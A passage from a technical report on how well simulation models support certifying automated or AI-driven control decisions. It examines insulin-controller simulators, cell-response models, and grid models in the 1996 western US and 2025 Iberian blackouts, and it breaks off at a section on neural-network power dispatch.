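| Question | May doctors try this controller on volunteers in a clinic? | May patients sleep at home with this controller switched on? |
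| Context of use | Glucose after a single meal, at rest | Months of meals, exercise, illness and faulty sensors |
| Model influence | High, since simulation replaces the animal tests | High, since there is no other evidence |
| Harm from a wrong decision | Limited, because staff measure blood glucose and can treat a fall | Possibly fatal |
| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Evidence needed | Realistic variation between patients, realistic sensor errors, and tests of extreme failures | All of that, plus accurate predictions of low glucose in new patients under everyday conditions |

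The same simulator can be good enough to justify a supervised clinical trial but not to certify an AI system that adjusts insulin doses at home, because the protections against its errors differ. In the clinic, staff acted as a runtime monitor with an effective fallback, which made a fairly large model error tolerable. At home, the sensor, the pump's dose limits and an alarm would have to provide that protection.

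The FDA's guidance lists eight categories of evidence, including code checks, calibration, uncertainty quantification and comparisons with laboratory or clinical data. One category, population-based validation, compares a virtual group with a real group instead of matching individuals. This suits a decision about whether to start a trial, but it can hide errors that matter to a single patient. If glucose were 20 mg/dL lower than predicted in half the patients and 20 mg/dL higher in the other half, the predicted group average would be correct, but the first half would be closer to dangerously low glucose than the model showed.

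The procedure also gives no bounded-risk guarantee. It helps experts decide whether the evidence is adequate for a decision, but it does not estimate P(not S), the chance that the model is unsound. A certifier who needed that number would have to get it from records of real patients.

Machine-learned models are a further difficulty. The 2023 guidance covers models built from physical or biological mechanisms. It does not cover standalone AI models, as MedTech Intelligence reported in *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. In January 2025, FDA published separate draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about drugs. That draft also starts from the context of use.

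The International Council for Harmonisation, which aligns drug rules between countries, adopted *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development*, known as M15, on 29 January 2026, and the FDA issued it as US guidance that June. M15 adds the concept of *model impact*, which is how far the proposed use of a model departs from the evidence regulators normally expect. By this definition, replacing a clinical trial with virtual patients would have a high impact.

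Practice lags behind M15. For each of five organ systems, Balmus and colleagues looked for the simulation study that came closest to meeting it. Four of the five studies had not defined their context of use. One of those four used the UVA/Padova simulator to compare fast-acting insulins. Its simulated insulin levels matched measurements from 19 people, but the researchers had calibrated the model with those same measurements.

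### Why the response of a cell is harder to predict

Researchers also want to predict how a cell responds when a gene is switched on or off. A good model could help them choose drug targets, and anyone certifying gene therapies designed by an AI system would need something like it. Several groups have trained large neural networks on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, hoping the networks would learn general rules about how genes affect one another.

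Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025, *Nature Methods*) tested seven deep-learning models against deliberately simple rules. One test used data from human leukaemia cells in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models were trained on the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other pairs. The simple rule added the separate effects of the two genes. If activating gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5 when both are activated.

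None of the deep-learning models beat simple addition of the individual effects. This is a poor result for safety because addition cannot predict interactions, and a dangerous surprise from combining two harmless changes would be an interaction. The comparison covers only models available at the time, and rankings can depend on the score. An average over many genes, most of which barely change, favours models that predict little change. Even so, a certifier would want a model that clearly beats addition before relying on it for combinations nobody has tried.

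Cell models are harder to check than the diabetes simulator, partly because of what can be measured. An insulin controller has to keep blood glucose within known limits, and a sensor can track it in a living patient. A cell has thousands of active genes, and the usual way of measuring all their activity destroys the cell, so researchers have to compare treated cells with different, untreated ones. Gene activity also has no threshold equivalent to 70 mg/dL, the level below which blood glucose is considered too low. Whether a shift in the activity of 500 genes is harmful depends on the tissue and often on the person.

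Feedback also helps the insulin controller. If glucose falls faster than the model predicted, the controller can stop the pump and the patient can eat sugar. A permanent change to a patient's genes can't be corrected this way, so the prediction has to be right before anyone acts on it.

Laboratories can repeat gene experiments much faster than researchers can observe patients' meals, because they can alter thousands of genes in parallel. But humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes 200 million possible pairs, and the leukaemia experiments covered 124 of them. Cells in a dish also lack the blood supply, immune system and neighbouring tissues that shape their response in the body. Even a model that correctly predicted the effect of every pair in the dish would need testing in people, as the insulin controllers did.

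## The western US blackout of 1996 and the rules for testing grid models

When a blackout hit western North America on 10 August 1996, the standard planning model could not reproduce it, even after engineers had entered the actual sequence of failures. This matters because a power grid is a good candidate for a bounded-risk guarantee, if one is possible for any large physical system. People designed and built all of a grid's equipment, and engineers have known its governing equations for about a century, whereas nobody knows those of a whole human cell.

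### How engineers model a grid

A steady-state model calculates the voltage at every node and the flow on every line. Grids carry alternating current, whose voltage rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. Power flows from places where this wave is ahead to places where it lags. On a line with negligible losses, the flow is

P = (V₁ × V₂ / X) × sin(θ₁ − θ₂).

V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends of the line, θ₁ − θ₂ is the angle by which the first voltage wave leads the second, and X is the line's reactance, which opposes alternating current. At every node, the power produced minus the power used must equal the power leaving along the lines. A computer solves these power-flow equations for all the nodes together. It also solves similar equations for reactive power, which does no useful work but supports the voltage.

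A dynamic simulation calculates what happens in the seconds after a disturbance. A generator speeds up when its turbine supplies more power than the grid takes from it. In the simplest version,

M × d²θ/dt² = P_in − P_out − D × dθ/dt,

where M is the generator's inertia and D is the damping, which takes energy out of any swing. If the generators in one region get ahead of the others, they send out more power, which slows them down, and they overshoot like a weight on a spring. Real simulations add thousands of equations for control systems and customers' equipment, all of which can affect the damping.

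Engineers express damping as a ratio ζ. Each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times as large as the one before, so a ratio of 8% makes each swing 40% smaller. If ζ is negative, the swings grow until protective relays disconnect the lines.

### The check for losing any one component

Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N components to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. Software removes each component from the model in turn, recalculates the flows and reports any overload or unacceptable voltage. This takes 10,000 calculations for 10,000 components, but checking every pair would take 50 million, so operators study only selected pairs. After a real loss, they have to adjust the grid until it could survive another.

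Control rooms repeat N-1 screening every few minutes, and planners use it before they let a crew switch off a line for repairs, so it is already a routine model-based check on operators' actions. Meters on the lines soon reveal large errors in the predicted flows. But N-1 screening, like the check on the optimiser's switching plans, gives no probability of harm, and its usual steady-state form cannot detect growing oscillations. Proofs about neural networks that dispatch power also miss these oscillations if they use only steady-state equations.

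### Six minutes in August 1996

On that hot Saturday, the Pacific Northwest was sending large amounts of power to California over alternating-current lines and a direct-current line. Two major lines and a transformer were already out of service. At 15:42 another line, carrying 1,300 megawatts (MW), sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power moved to other lines, loading some to as much as 115% of their rating. Five minutes later, a faulty relay disconnected one of these lines and another sagged into a tree. At about the same time, 13 generators at the McNary dam on the Columbia River began shutting down one after another because their protection systems malfunctioned.

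Power started to swing between north and south about once every four seconds. To replace McNary's output, an automatic control system raised output at other dams, mostly farther up the river, which put more load on already strained lines. The swings grew, and power on the direct-current line began to swing as well. At 15:48:52 relays disconnected the alternating-current lines to California. The western grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

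In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999), Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt describe replaying these events in a simulation. All three worked at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the region's transmission network. They matched the model to the conditions measured before the later line failures and entered the events in order. They began with the standard database, which combined data supplied by individual utilities.

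In this simulation the oscillations died out, the voltage did not decline, the direct-current line carried steady power, and the grid's frequency fell only 60% as far as it had in the real event. In a discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur, three engineers from the consultancy Powertech Labs, put the standard model's damping at 8.1%. The recordings showed −7.62% just before the break-up. With the model's damping, each swing would have been 40% smaller than the last, but the real swings grew by about 60% each time, doubling in size roughly every seven seconds.

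The grid had lost several components by then, so the N-1 rule alone did not guarantee that it would survive. Testing more outages would not have been enough, because a dynamic simulation of the exact sequence of failures would still have shown a stable grid if it had used the standard data.

### Five changes to the model

Kosterev and colleagues judged the simulation by the frequency and damping of the swings, the behaviour of the direct-current line, the average voltages and flows, and the relative timing of the swings in different places. They changed five parts of the model to match the recordings.

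| Part of the grid | In the standard data | In the revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line | Two terminals with simplified controls | Four terminals with detailed controls, some of which reach their limits when the voltage is low |
| Automatic control of generation | Missing | Raises output at three dams after the McNary generators shut down |
| Large steam turbines | Raise output soon after the frequency falls | No response, because their boilers can take minutes to react |
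| Voltage control at power stations near the lower Columbia | Important controls and limits missing | Plant controls, limits on voltage support, and an operator's intervention at one station |
| Customers' equipment in the Northwest and Canada | Draws the same current whatever the voltage | A mixture of motors, such as those in air conditioners and irrigation pumps, and other equipment |

The change to the model's steam turbines brought the simulated fall in frequency very close to the recorded one. After the first four changes, the simulated swings still had too much damping, so the engineers changed how the model represented customers' equipment to reduce the remaining difference. The revised model then reproduced the growing swings.

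| Stage | Recorded swings | Simulated swings |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 per second, damping 0% | 0.247 per second, damping 0% |
| After other dams raised output | 0.242 per second, damping −2.66% | 0.237 per second, damping −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 per second, damping −7.62% | 0.208 per second, damping −6.35% |

### Whether the revised model could predict the next blackout

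The match is close, but Kosterev and colleagues already had the recordings when they chose the changes. Engineers could check four of the five changes against how real equipment was designed and operated. The fifth, to customers' equipment, is less well supported because it relied on an estimate of what people had switched on that afternoon.

Morison, Yirga and Kundur had reproduced the growing swings without modelling motors, by assuming that much of the customers' equipment drew constant power whatever the voltage. The two teams also found different remedies. In the Powertech model, adding a capacitor at one site to support the voltage improved the damping only from −3.2% to −2.7%, whereas retuning the controls at three power plants in southern California stopped the swings from growing. Kosterev and colleagues found that capacitors at three sites could have prevented the blackout. The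 teams tested different sets of capacitors, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But the case supports the warning by Oreskes and colleagues that quite different models can reproduce the same data.

Kosterev and colleagues replied that a model which fits one set of conditions may not fit others. They were criticizing Powertech's assumption about customers' equipment, but the point applies to their own model too. John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory asked whether the revised model also reproduced earlier generator failures at the Palo Verde plant. That would have been a better test, because nobody had adjusted the model to match those events. Kosterev and colleagues reported no such comparison in their reply.

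Hauer also pointed out that a working group had reported most of the modelling faults years earlier. Kosterev and colleagues agreed that the western utilities' council had approved recommendations from its working groups without carrying them out. People could therefore have corrected most of the 1996 modelling error before the blackout. The mix of motors running on a particular afternoon is harder to know in advance. In slides for NASPI (2013), an industry group that promotes precise grid measurements, Kosterev wrote that engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events accurately, but that such models predict future responses only in principle, not in detail.

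Measurements could have given some warning without a better model. By Hauer's figures, damping was 8.4% that morning, 3.7% when a major line failed at 14:52, and 3.5% after the line failure at 15:42. Hauer proposed tracking such values during operation, which would be a kind of runtime monitoring. Bonneville later installed an alarm for the angle between two distant points on the grid. That angle had widened from 59 to 69 degrees after the 15:42 failure. If we treat the whole path as a single line carrying the same power, the formula above implies that the pull holding the two regions together became about a third weaker.

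The planning software still represented the direct-current line poorly, so the engineers also allowed for model error by lowering an operating limit by 150 MW for the summer of 1997. Kosterev and colleagues concluded that grids need several layers of defence. A scheme to split the western grid in a controlled way was out of service on the day of the blackout, which made the damage much worse.

### What counts as an acceptable match

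After the blackout, the western council required tests of power plants, with updates every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). Engineers measured how each generator's controls responded and used the results to correct the model. Even a model that starts out accurate needs regular checks. In *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, Allen and Kosterev (2013) warn that models drift from the real grid as equipment changes and small discrepancies accumulate.

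The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) later wrote national standards for testing grid models. Its standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and those on modelling have names beginning with MOD. FERC's *Generator Verification Reliability Standards* (2014) approved three MOD standards on testing generators and their controls. NERC's *MOD-033-1* (2014), which covers the model of the whole grid, requires planners to compare simulations with real operation and to write their own guidelines for deciding which differences are unacceptable.

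The latest version, MOD-033-3, still sets no numerical tolerance. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025) offers examples for steady-state models, but describes them as illustrative.

| Quantity | Example of an acceptable difference |
|---|---|
| Voltage at 500 kilovolts or more | 2% |
| Voltage on lower-voltage transmission lines | 3% or 4% |
| Real power flow | 10% or 100 MW |
| Reactive power flow | 20% or 200 megavars |
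| Loading of a line | 10% of its normal rating |

These figures are too loose for a checker to approve plans right up to the limit. If the model predicts that a line will carry 95% of its rating, and an error of 10% of the rating is acceptable, the actual load could be 105%. The checker would have to reject any plan with a predicted load above 90%. Even then, NERC does not say how often the error may exceed 10%, so the checker would not know how often that margin would be too small.

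For dynamic simulations, planners may plot the simulated and recorded curves together and judge by eye whether they look similar. That test would have shown that the standard model of 1996 was wrong. NERC also suggests that the rise time of the simulated response should be within 20% of the real one. But rise time describes only the initial movement, so a simulation could meet this criterion even if its swings died out while the real ones grew.

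Planners must make a dynamic comparison at least every 24 months if a suitable disturbance occurs, and they then have another 24 months to complete it. An error introduced just after one disturbance could therefore go unnoticed for almost four years. By the 3/n rule, a planner would need 300 comparisons without a failure to show that the model fails in at most 1% of disturbances, which would take 600 years at one comparison every two years. The 62 planning organisations in FERC's records could together make 300 comparisons in about ten years, but each would be testing a different part of the grid.

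Control-room software estimates missing meter readings by fitting a grid model to the readings it has. NERC warns that if planners test the same model against those estimates, it can look more accurate than it is.

### Solar, wind and battery plants

A conventional generator is a heavy rotating machine whose response to a disturbance depends largely on physics. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which electronic inverters convert to alternating current, and most modern wind turbines use similar electronics. An inverter's response depends on its software and settings, which the manufacturer may keep secret. An inverter can cut its output within milliseconds if the voltage leaves the range its settings allow.

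On 9 May 2021, a short circuit occurred near Odessa, Texas. The grid's protection cleared it normally, but solar plants up to 200 miles away together cut their output by more than 1,100 MW (NERC, 2021). A similar disturbance occurred there in 2022. NERC also examined two disturbances involving batteries. It found that every affected battery plant had partly shut down after ordinary short circuits, and that most of the inverters came from companies that also supply solar plants.

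These events undermine an assumption of N-1 screening. The software removes one component at a time and keeps the others connected unless their own models predict otherwise. If one fault makes dozens of solar plants cut their output together, a check that removes only the faulty line leaves out the lost solar output.

Some of the models had the wrong settings. NERC issued an alert about this, then a more serious one because the problems persisted. Slides from Texas RE (2025), which oversees grid reliability in Texas, report that the voltage and frequency limits in plant models did not match how real inverters behaved. Planning models could not reproduce what the plants had done.

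The models also had a structural error. Large grids carry power in three sets of wires, called phases, and planners usually simulate them with *positive-sequence* models, which treat the phases as balanced. But many short circuits affect only one phase, and an inverter may react to that phase alone. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025) concludes that positive-sequence models cannot properly represent most causes of the solar losses near Odessa. Representing them requires an *electromagnetic transient* model, which calculates the voltage wave in each phase at very short time steps. Such models need detailed information from the manufacturer and far more computing power.

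In Order 901 of 2023, FERC cited 12 NERC reports on how inverter-based plants had behaved in disturbances and told NERC to write new standards. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) accepted five of these standards in February 2026. A final group was still in development at the time, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Latest IBR Standards* (2026). One of the five, MOD-026-2, became mandatory on 1 April, according to the equipment maker GE Vernova. It requires owners to test plant models against measurements at least every ten years, and sooner if they change the equipment.

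Under the new standard, owners must confirm that the protection settings in a model match the plant's documents, which NERC calls "model verification", but they need not test the modelled protection against measurements. This gap is important because protection that disconnects a plant is one of the main dangers. NERC has a good reason not to require such tests, since owners cannot stage a large short circuit on the grid just to test a plant, and a suitable accident may never happen.

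Manufacturers test individual inverters, and engineers use the results to build a detailed model of the whole plant, then check the simpler planning model against it. The detailed model must also match a small test or a recorded disturbance from the real plant. But for the severe faults that matter most, the final check only compares two simulations. If both have the same wrong setting, they can agree and still fail to predict that the plant will disconnect.

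Some older plants will have no detailed model of their own, because their manufacturers no longer support one. Six US grid operators objected to exempting these plants and said that planners could not assess reliability accurately without the models. NERC answered that building the models would require owners to deliberately stress their plants, which could itself endanger the grid. FERC sided with NERC, partly because planners can instead use a generic model with values from similar plants. That is a sensible compromise for planning, but a certifier would have to treat such a plant's response to a severe fault as uncertain.

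### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers' electrical equipment was the last part of the 1996 model that the engineers had to change, and it has since become harder to model. A data centre can switch to backup power to protect its computers when the grid's voltage dips. Demand on the grid then drops suddenly, leaving generators producing more than people are using, which pushes up the frequency and can also raise the voltage. Excessive voltage was central to the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

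On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing 3.8 gigawatts disconnected from the grid in Northern Virginia. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that this was the largest such event in the history of PJM, which runs the grid there and in other Mid-Atlantic states. The lost demand was more than three times the solar generation lost near Odessa in 2021. The danger was already known, because NERC had investigated a similar event in 2024, as *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) points out. A planning model would miss this danger if it treated data centres as passive customers that stay connected when the voltage dips. *Bringing a Power Plant's Worth of Load Onto the Grid* (POWER Magazine, 2026) argues that data centres behave nothing like passive customers and are joining the grid faster than the reliability rules were designed to handle.

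*FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) reported that only days before the July event, FERC had told NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing sites. PJM then began considering "ride-through" rules, which would require data centres to stay connected through specified disturbances. Unlike better modelling alone, such rules make the real equipment behave more like the model, so the certifier has fewer possible responses to consider. They work only if the owners comply and someone tests that the equipment stays connected.

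NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's draft standards apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Planners will still have to estimate how smaller customers respond. Loads far below 50 MW, such as the air conditioners and irrigation pumps of 1996, can matter when many react at once.

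## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Rooftop solar panels are another kind of small equipment that can affect a power grid when many units react at once. Panels that switched off together contributed to the blackout of 28 April 2025, which hit all of mainland Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, some for 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, convened 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate, and they published a 472-page final report on 20 March 2026. The panel's summary, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first ever due to overvoltage.

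### Voltage and reactive power

Excessive voltage can damage equipment, so protective relays disconnect a plant when its voltage gets too high. Voltage depends largely on the local balance of reactive power, which moves back and forth between electric and magnetic fields. A surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. A transmission line both produces and consumes reactive power. Its net production is roughly

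Q = B × V² − X × I²,

where V is the voltage, I is the current, X is the line's reactance, and B measures how strongly the line acts as a capacitor. If the current halves, consumption falls to a quarter but production stays the same. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up, and the higher voltage makes them produce still more reactive power.

Operators can remove surplus reactive power by connecting *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb it. Power stations can absorb it too. In Spain, conventional stations were supposed to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, but most wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that when such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 megavars less. The voltage then rises, and if it rises enough to disconnect a plant, the grid also loses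 the rest of that plant's absorption.

### From the oscillations to the collapse

At 12:03, power began to swing across Spain and Portugal about once every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this to a power-electronic converter in southern Spain. At 12:19, a slower swing began, in which large parts of the European grid moved against one another about once every five seconds. Spanish and French operators cut exports to France, switched lines back into service in Spain and changed the controls of the direct-current link between the two countries.

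Both oscillations died out. Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, report that operators had switched in 11 lines and that damping rose from near zero to about 6% in the first oscillation and 4% in the second. But the extra lines produced reactive power, and lower exports reduced the current on the lines. Both effects raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. By 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid had settled below 420 kV, well within Spanish limits.

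| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Smaller ones cut theirs or disconnect, removing another 208 MW. The voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces producing 928 MW disconnect |
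| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | The whole peninsula is without power |

When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV. Its relay measured the 220 kV side, where the transformer's fixed setting made the voltage proportionally higher. Albustami and Taha add that the plants connected through it had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, so this trip removed more absorption than the 500 MW of output cuts before it.

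Automatic schemes then disconnected customers to stop the fall in frequency. This is the right response to a shortage of generation, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports the panel's finding that the schemes worked as designed but were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse".

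### The causes as errors in a model

The panel concluded that several factors combined to cause the blackout. A checker predicting the effects of an action that morning could have misjudged each one in a different way.

| Cause | What the investigators found | Error in a checker's model |
|---|---|---|
| Protection settings | At least ten disconnections did not comply with the rules. Some relays acted without any delay | Parametric: the equations are right, but the thresholds and delays are wrong |
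| Rooftop solar | Many units below 1 MW disconnected, and no operator could see their output | Structural, if the model leaves them out |
| Conventional power stations | Several met their reactive-power target less than 75% of the time | Scenario: the model assumes that plants follow the rules |
| Sudden cuts in output | Many renewable plants had no limit on how fast they could change output | Scenario: the model assumes steadier production |
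| Chain of overvoltage trips | No earlier European blackout had developed this way | Structural: the model has no mechanism by which one trip causes the next |

Wrong settings are the easiest of these errors to correct, because an engineer can inspect a relay. The trade publication Digital Substation, which gives the figure of ten trips, reports that some relays measured the voltage far from the point where the plant joined the grid. In a model that used the legally required settings at that point, those plants would have stayed connected.

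Rooftop solar units are harder to model. Net demand on the distribution grids rose by about 317 MW in the minute before the Granada trip. Based on data from two manufacturers, the panel attributed part of this rise to small solar systems switching off. A checker could model these systems as a group, but nobody was measuring how many were running or how close each was to its limit.

Part of the problem with conventional stations was the rule they had to follow. A station passed if at least nine of the twelve readings in an hour met the target, and the rule set no response time, so a station could comply while giving no useful help during a sudden voltage rise. According to figures Albustami and Taha take from the final report, just before the voltage rose, fixed-ratio renewable plants in the south were absorbing 2,300 megavars and conventional units only 74.

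A checker could also have failed because its safety specification was wrong. European grid operators classify incidents by criteria that count high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. According to the chapter of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, so it did not count, and neither did the earlier oscillations. The criteria are meant for classifying incidents afterwards, but a checker that used them as its specification would have missed the overvoltage that started the cascade.

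### What the day-ahead studies concluded

Digital Substation reports that official calculations rated the grid N-1 secure, meaning able to withstand the loss of any single component, throughout the morning. But the cascade began when a single transformer disconnected, and the whole peninsula lost power 32 seconds later. The output cuts had already changed the grid before the transformer disconnected, but a calculation that assumes the other plants stay connected could not have shown the cascade anyway.

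The day before the blackout, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, studied how many generators it needed for voltage control and where. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), one of the two generators chosen for the southwest became unavailable that night, and Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement. On the day of the blackout, fewer large generators were controlling the voltage than on any earlier day of 2025. EPRI is a US non-profit research institute, and the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which own some of the plants involved, paid for the review.

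The public reports that EPRI examined did not explain this decision or state which of the lines that operators later reconnected the study had included. If the study assumed that those lines would stay disconnected, its voltage predictions no longer applied once operators reconnected them. Certificates based on day-ahead studies would need to state such assumptions and expire when one of them fails.

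The grid had shown warning signs in the previous week. On the evening of 22 April, the voltage rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV at some places in the southwest, and protection systems disconnected some companies from the grid. Two days later, the voltage fell by about as much, just as fast. On the morning of the blackout, operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage. Albustami and Taha conclude that the exact sequence would have been hard to predict but that the underlying weaknesses were already visible. A modeller who had studied the event of 22 April would have had good reason to add overvoltage trips to the list of failures.

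### How well simulations reproduced the event

At Granada, the voltage rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute. Albustami and Taha note that the panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of this rise, at most a quarter. Static models cannot capture everything that happens within a minute, but the gap is large given that the investigators already knew the sequence of events.

The panel also simulated ways the blackout might have been prevented. It found that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, but that more inertia from heavy rotating generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid. The first result fits the recorded sequence of events. But static models miss most of the voltage rise, so it is hard to trust an exact figure for how large the reserves should have been.

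Albustami and Taha tried to reproduce the mechanism on an artificial grid with 2,000 nodes. The grid did not collapse in any of 57 simulations of its original state and close variants. They made the grid more like Spain's, for example by adding solar plants, taking conventional generators offline and weakening the links to neighbouring areas. A 708 MW cut in renewable output then caused a cascade, and the area separated from its neighbours 4.1 seconds after the first trip. In the real event, the lines to France opened 5.1 seconds after the first Badajoz trip.

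The similarity was only partial. The simulated cascade began after 15 seconds instead of 57, a different plant tripped first, and the simulated area lost generation faster than Spain had. Albustami and Taha also chose the changes knowing what had happened, which makes the similarity less impressive. Their reconstruction supports the panel's account of the mechanism, since the cascade did not start when the plants controlled their own voltage. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the blackout from the data available that morning.

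Some of the data needed for a better test do not exist. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that the owners of some generators that disconnected early told the panel they do not record such events. The grid had too few high-speed recorders for the panel to reconstruct the oscillations completely. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that it lacked the information to judge load shedding in the distribution grids. The panel recommended that operators save a shared model of the European grid immediately after any major event and agree in advance how to exchange data.

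### The dispute between the grid operator and the generators

In its June 2025 report, Red Eléctrica called for rules that make generators fulfil their voltage-control obligations, and for a review of protection settings to prevent further incorrect disconnections. EPRI's review focuses more on the operator's decisions. It cites the generator that Red Eléctrica did not replace, the rapid manual switching, and hydroelectric plants that might have helped but stayed offline. EPRI states that it does not assign blame. It relied partly on data from the two companies that paid for the work, and it used the panel's factual report of October 2025, before the final analysis was available.

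The final report gives each side some support. Several conventional stations missed their targets, but the panel did not rule on whether they had broken the law. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) goes further by describing their reactive-power control as "non-compliant". The panel also criticised the rules themselves and the reliance on manually switched reactors. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, while some generators only had to stay connected up to that level, so the margin could have been zero even if every company had followed the rules.

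EPRI and Venkatasubramanian's team also differ over the damping measures. EPRI found damping close to zero during the oscillations and inferred that the measures had been relatively ineffective. But damping is always close to zero while an oscillation persists, so this is weak evidence of what the measures achieved. The rise in damping to 6% and 4% is better evidence that they worked, although 4% is below the 5% that EPRI describes as good practice. Operators cut exports and switched in lines at about the same time, so the measurements cannot show how much each action contributed.

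EPRI's doubt about the lines has some basis, because their effect depends heavily on which ones operators choose. In a model of the 1996 western US blackout, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues removed each of three parallel lines in turn. Removing either of the first two lowered damping from 4.8% to about 2%, while removing the third lowered it to −4.1%.

The public debate was more about renewable energy. Euronews (2026) reported that the outage raised doubts about Spain's dependence on it and about the planned closure of nuclear plants. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects claims that too much renewable energy or too little inertia caused the collapse. The way Spain operated its renewable plants did contribute, but other countries have long required such plants to help control voltage.

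### Whether a checker would have approved the damping measures

The panel did not consider this question, so the answer here is inferred from its findings. If a checker had examined the order to reconnect lines and cut exports at 12:20, its specification would have required the oscillations to die out and all flows and voltages to stay within their limits, even after the loss of one component. A dynamic model would probably have predicted better damping, and a steady-state model would have predicted a higher voltage that was still allowed. The checker would almost certainly have issued the certificate, and both predictions would have been correct for about ten minutes.

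To refuse the order, the checker would have needed to look beyond its immediate effect and allow for sudden output cuts in the next quarter of an hour. Its model would have had to include the voltage at each plant's relay, the relay's actual threshold and delay, and the support that conventional stations actually gave. It would also have had to disconnect plants during the simulation and recalculate the voltage after each trip. Red Eléctrica could have gathered much of this information beforehand if it had had the authority to demand it, but it still would not have known when the output cuts would come or exactly how rooftop panels would respond.

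Albustami and Taha's method depends heavily on such data. For each possible event, it calculates whether any relay could trip before voltage controls respond, and it certifies the event only if none could. In tests on 185 events in four model grids, it certified 110 when given accurate voltage readings at the relays, and none of those 110 caused a further trip within the one-second test period. With measurements from the transmission grid alone, it certified none. The tests compared the method only with simulations of the same grids, so they do not measure how often it would be wrong on a real one.

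A sound overapproximation could cover the missing information by assuming that any plant could cut its output at any time. In southern Spain, such cuts could have removed up to 2,300 megavars of absorption, about 14 times the amount lost with the Granada transformer. A checker that allowed for this would probably have refused the damping measures, but it might also have refused almost every other action that morning.

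Refusal would also have left the oscillations untreated, and they were dangerous in themselves. The checker would have been more useful comparing several plans, such as reconnecting fewer lines, adding shunt reactors afterwards, or starting hydroelectric units with controls that damp oscillations. A runtime monitor of the remaining voltage margin could have shown that more reactors were needed between 12:22, when the second oscillation ended, and 12:32. The panel found that manual control was too slow once the final 38 seconds began.

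Red Eléctrica has since begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage, according to a presentation by Bialek (2026). In Albustami and Taha's simulation, that change kept all the large renewable plants connected. It would also make certification easier, because if plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage, a sudden cut in output no longer removes a fixed share of the absorption. A checker can then allow for such cuts without refusing nearly every action.

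## Neural networks that dispatch power with worst-case proofs

The checker imagined for the Spanish grid would examine each order after someone had proposed it. Researchers have also worked with neural networks that decide how much each power station should generate, and have tried to prove in advance how badly any plan from a particular network could break a limit.

Grid operators make that decision by solving a problem called *optimal power flow*. They look for the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand while keeping every line, voltage and generator within its limits. Because wind, sunshine and demand are uncertain, operators have to solve the problem often and for many possible conditions, but the full equations are slow to solve. A neural network can learn from thousands of solved examples to predict a plan directly from demand. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud,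 Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks that were between 40 and 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver. But such a network's plans are only approximately right, and a slightly wrong plan can overload a line.

### Searching for the worst plan

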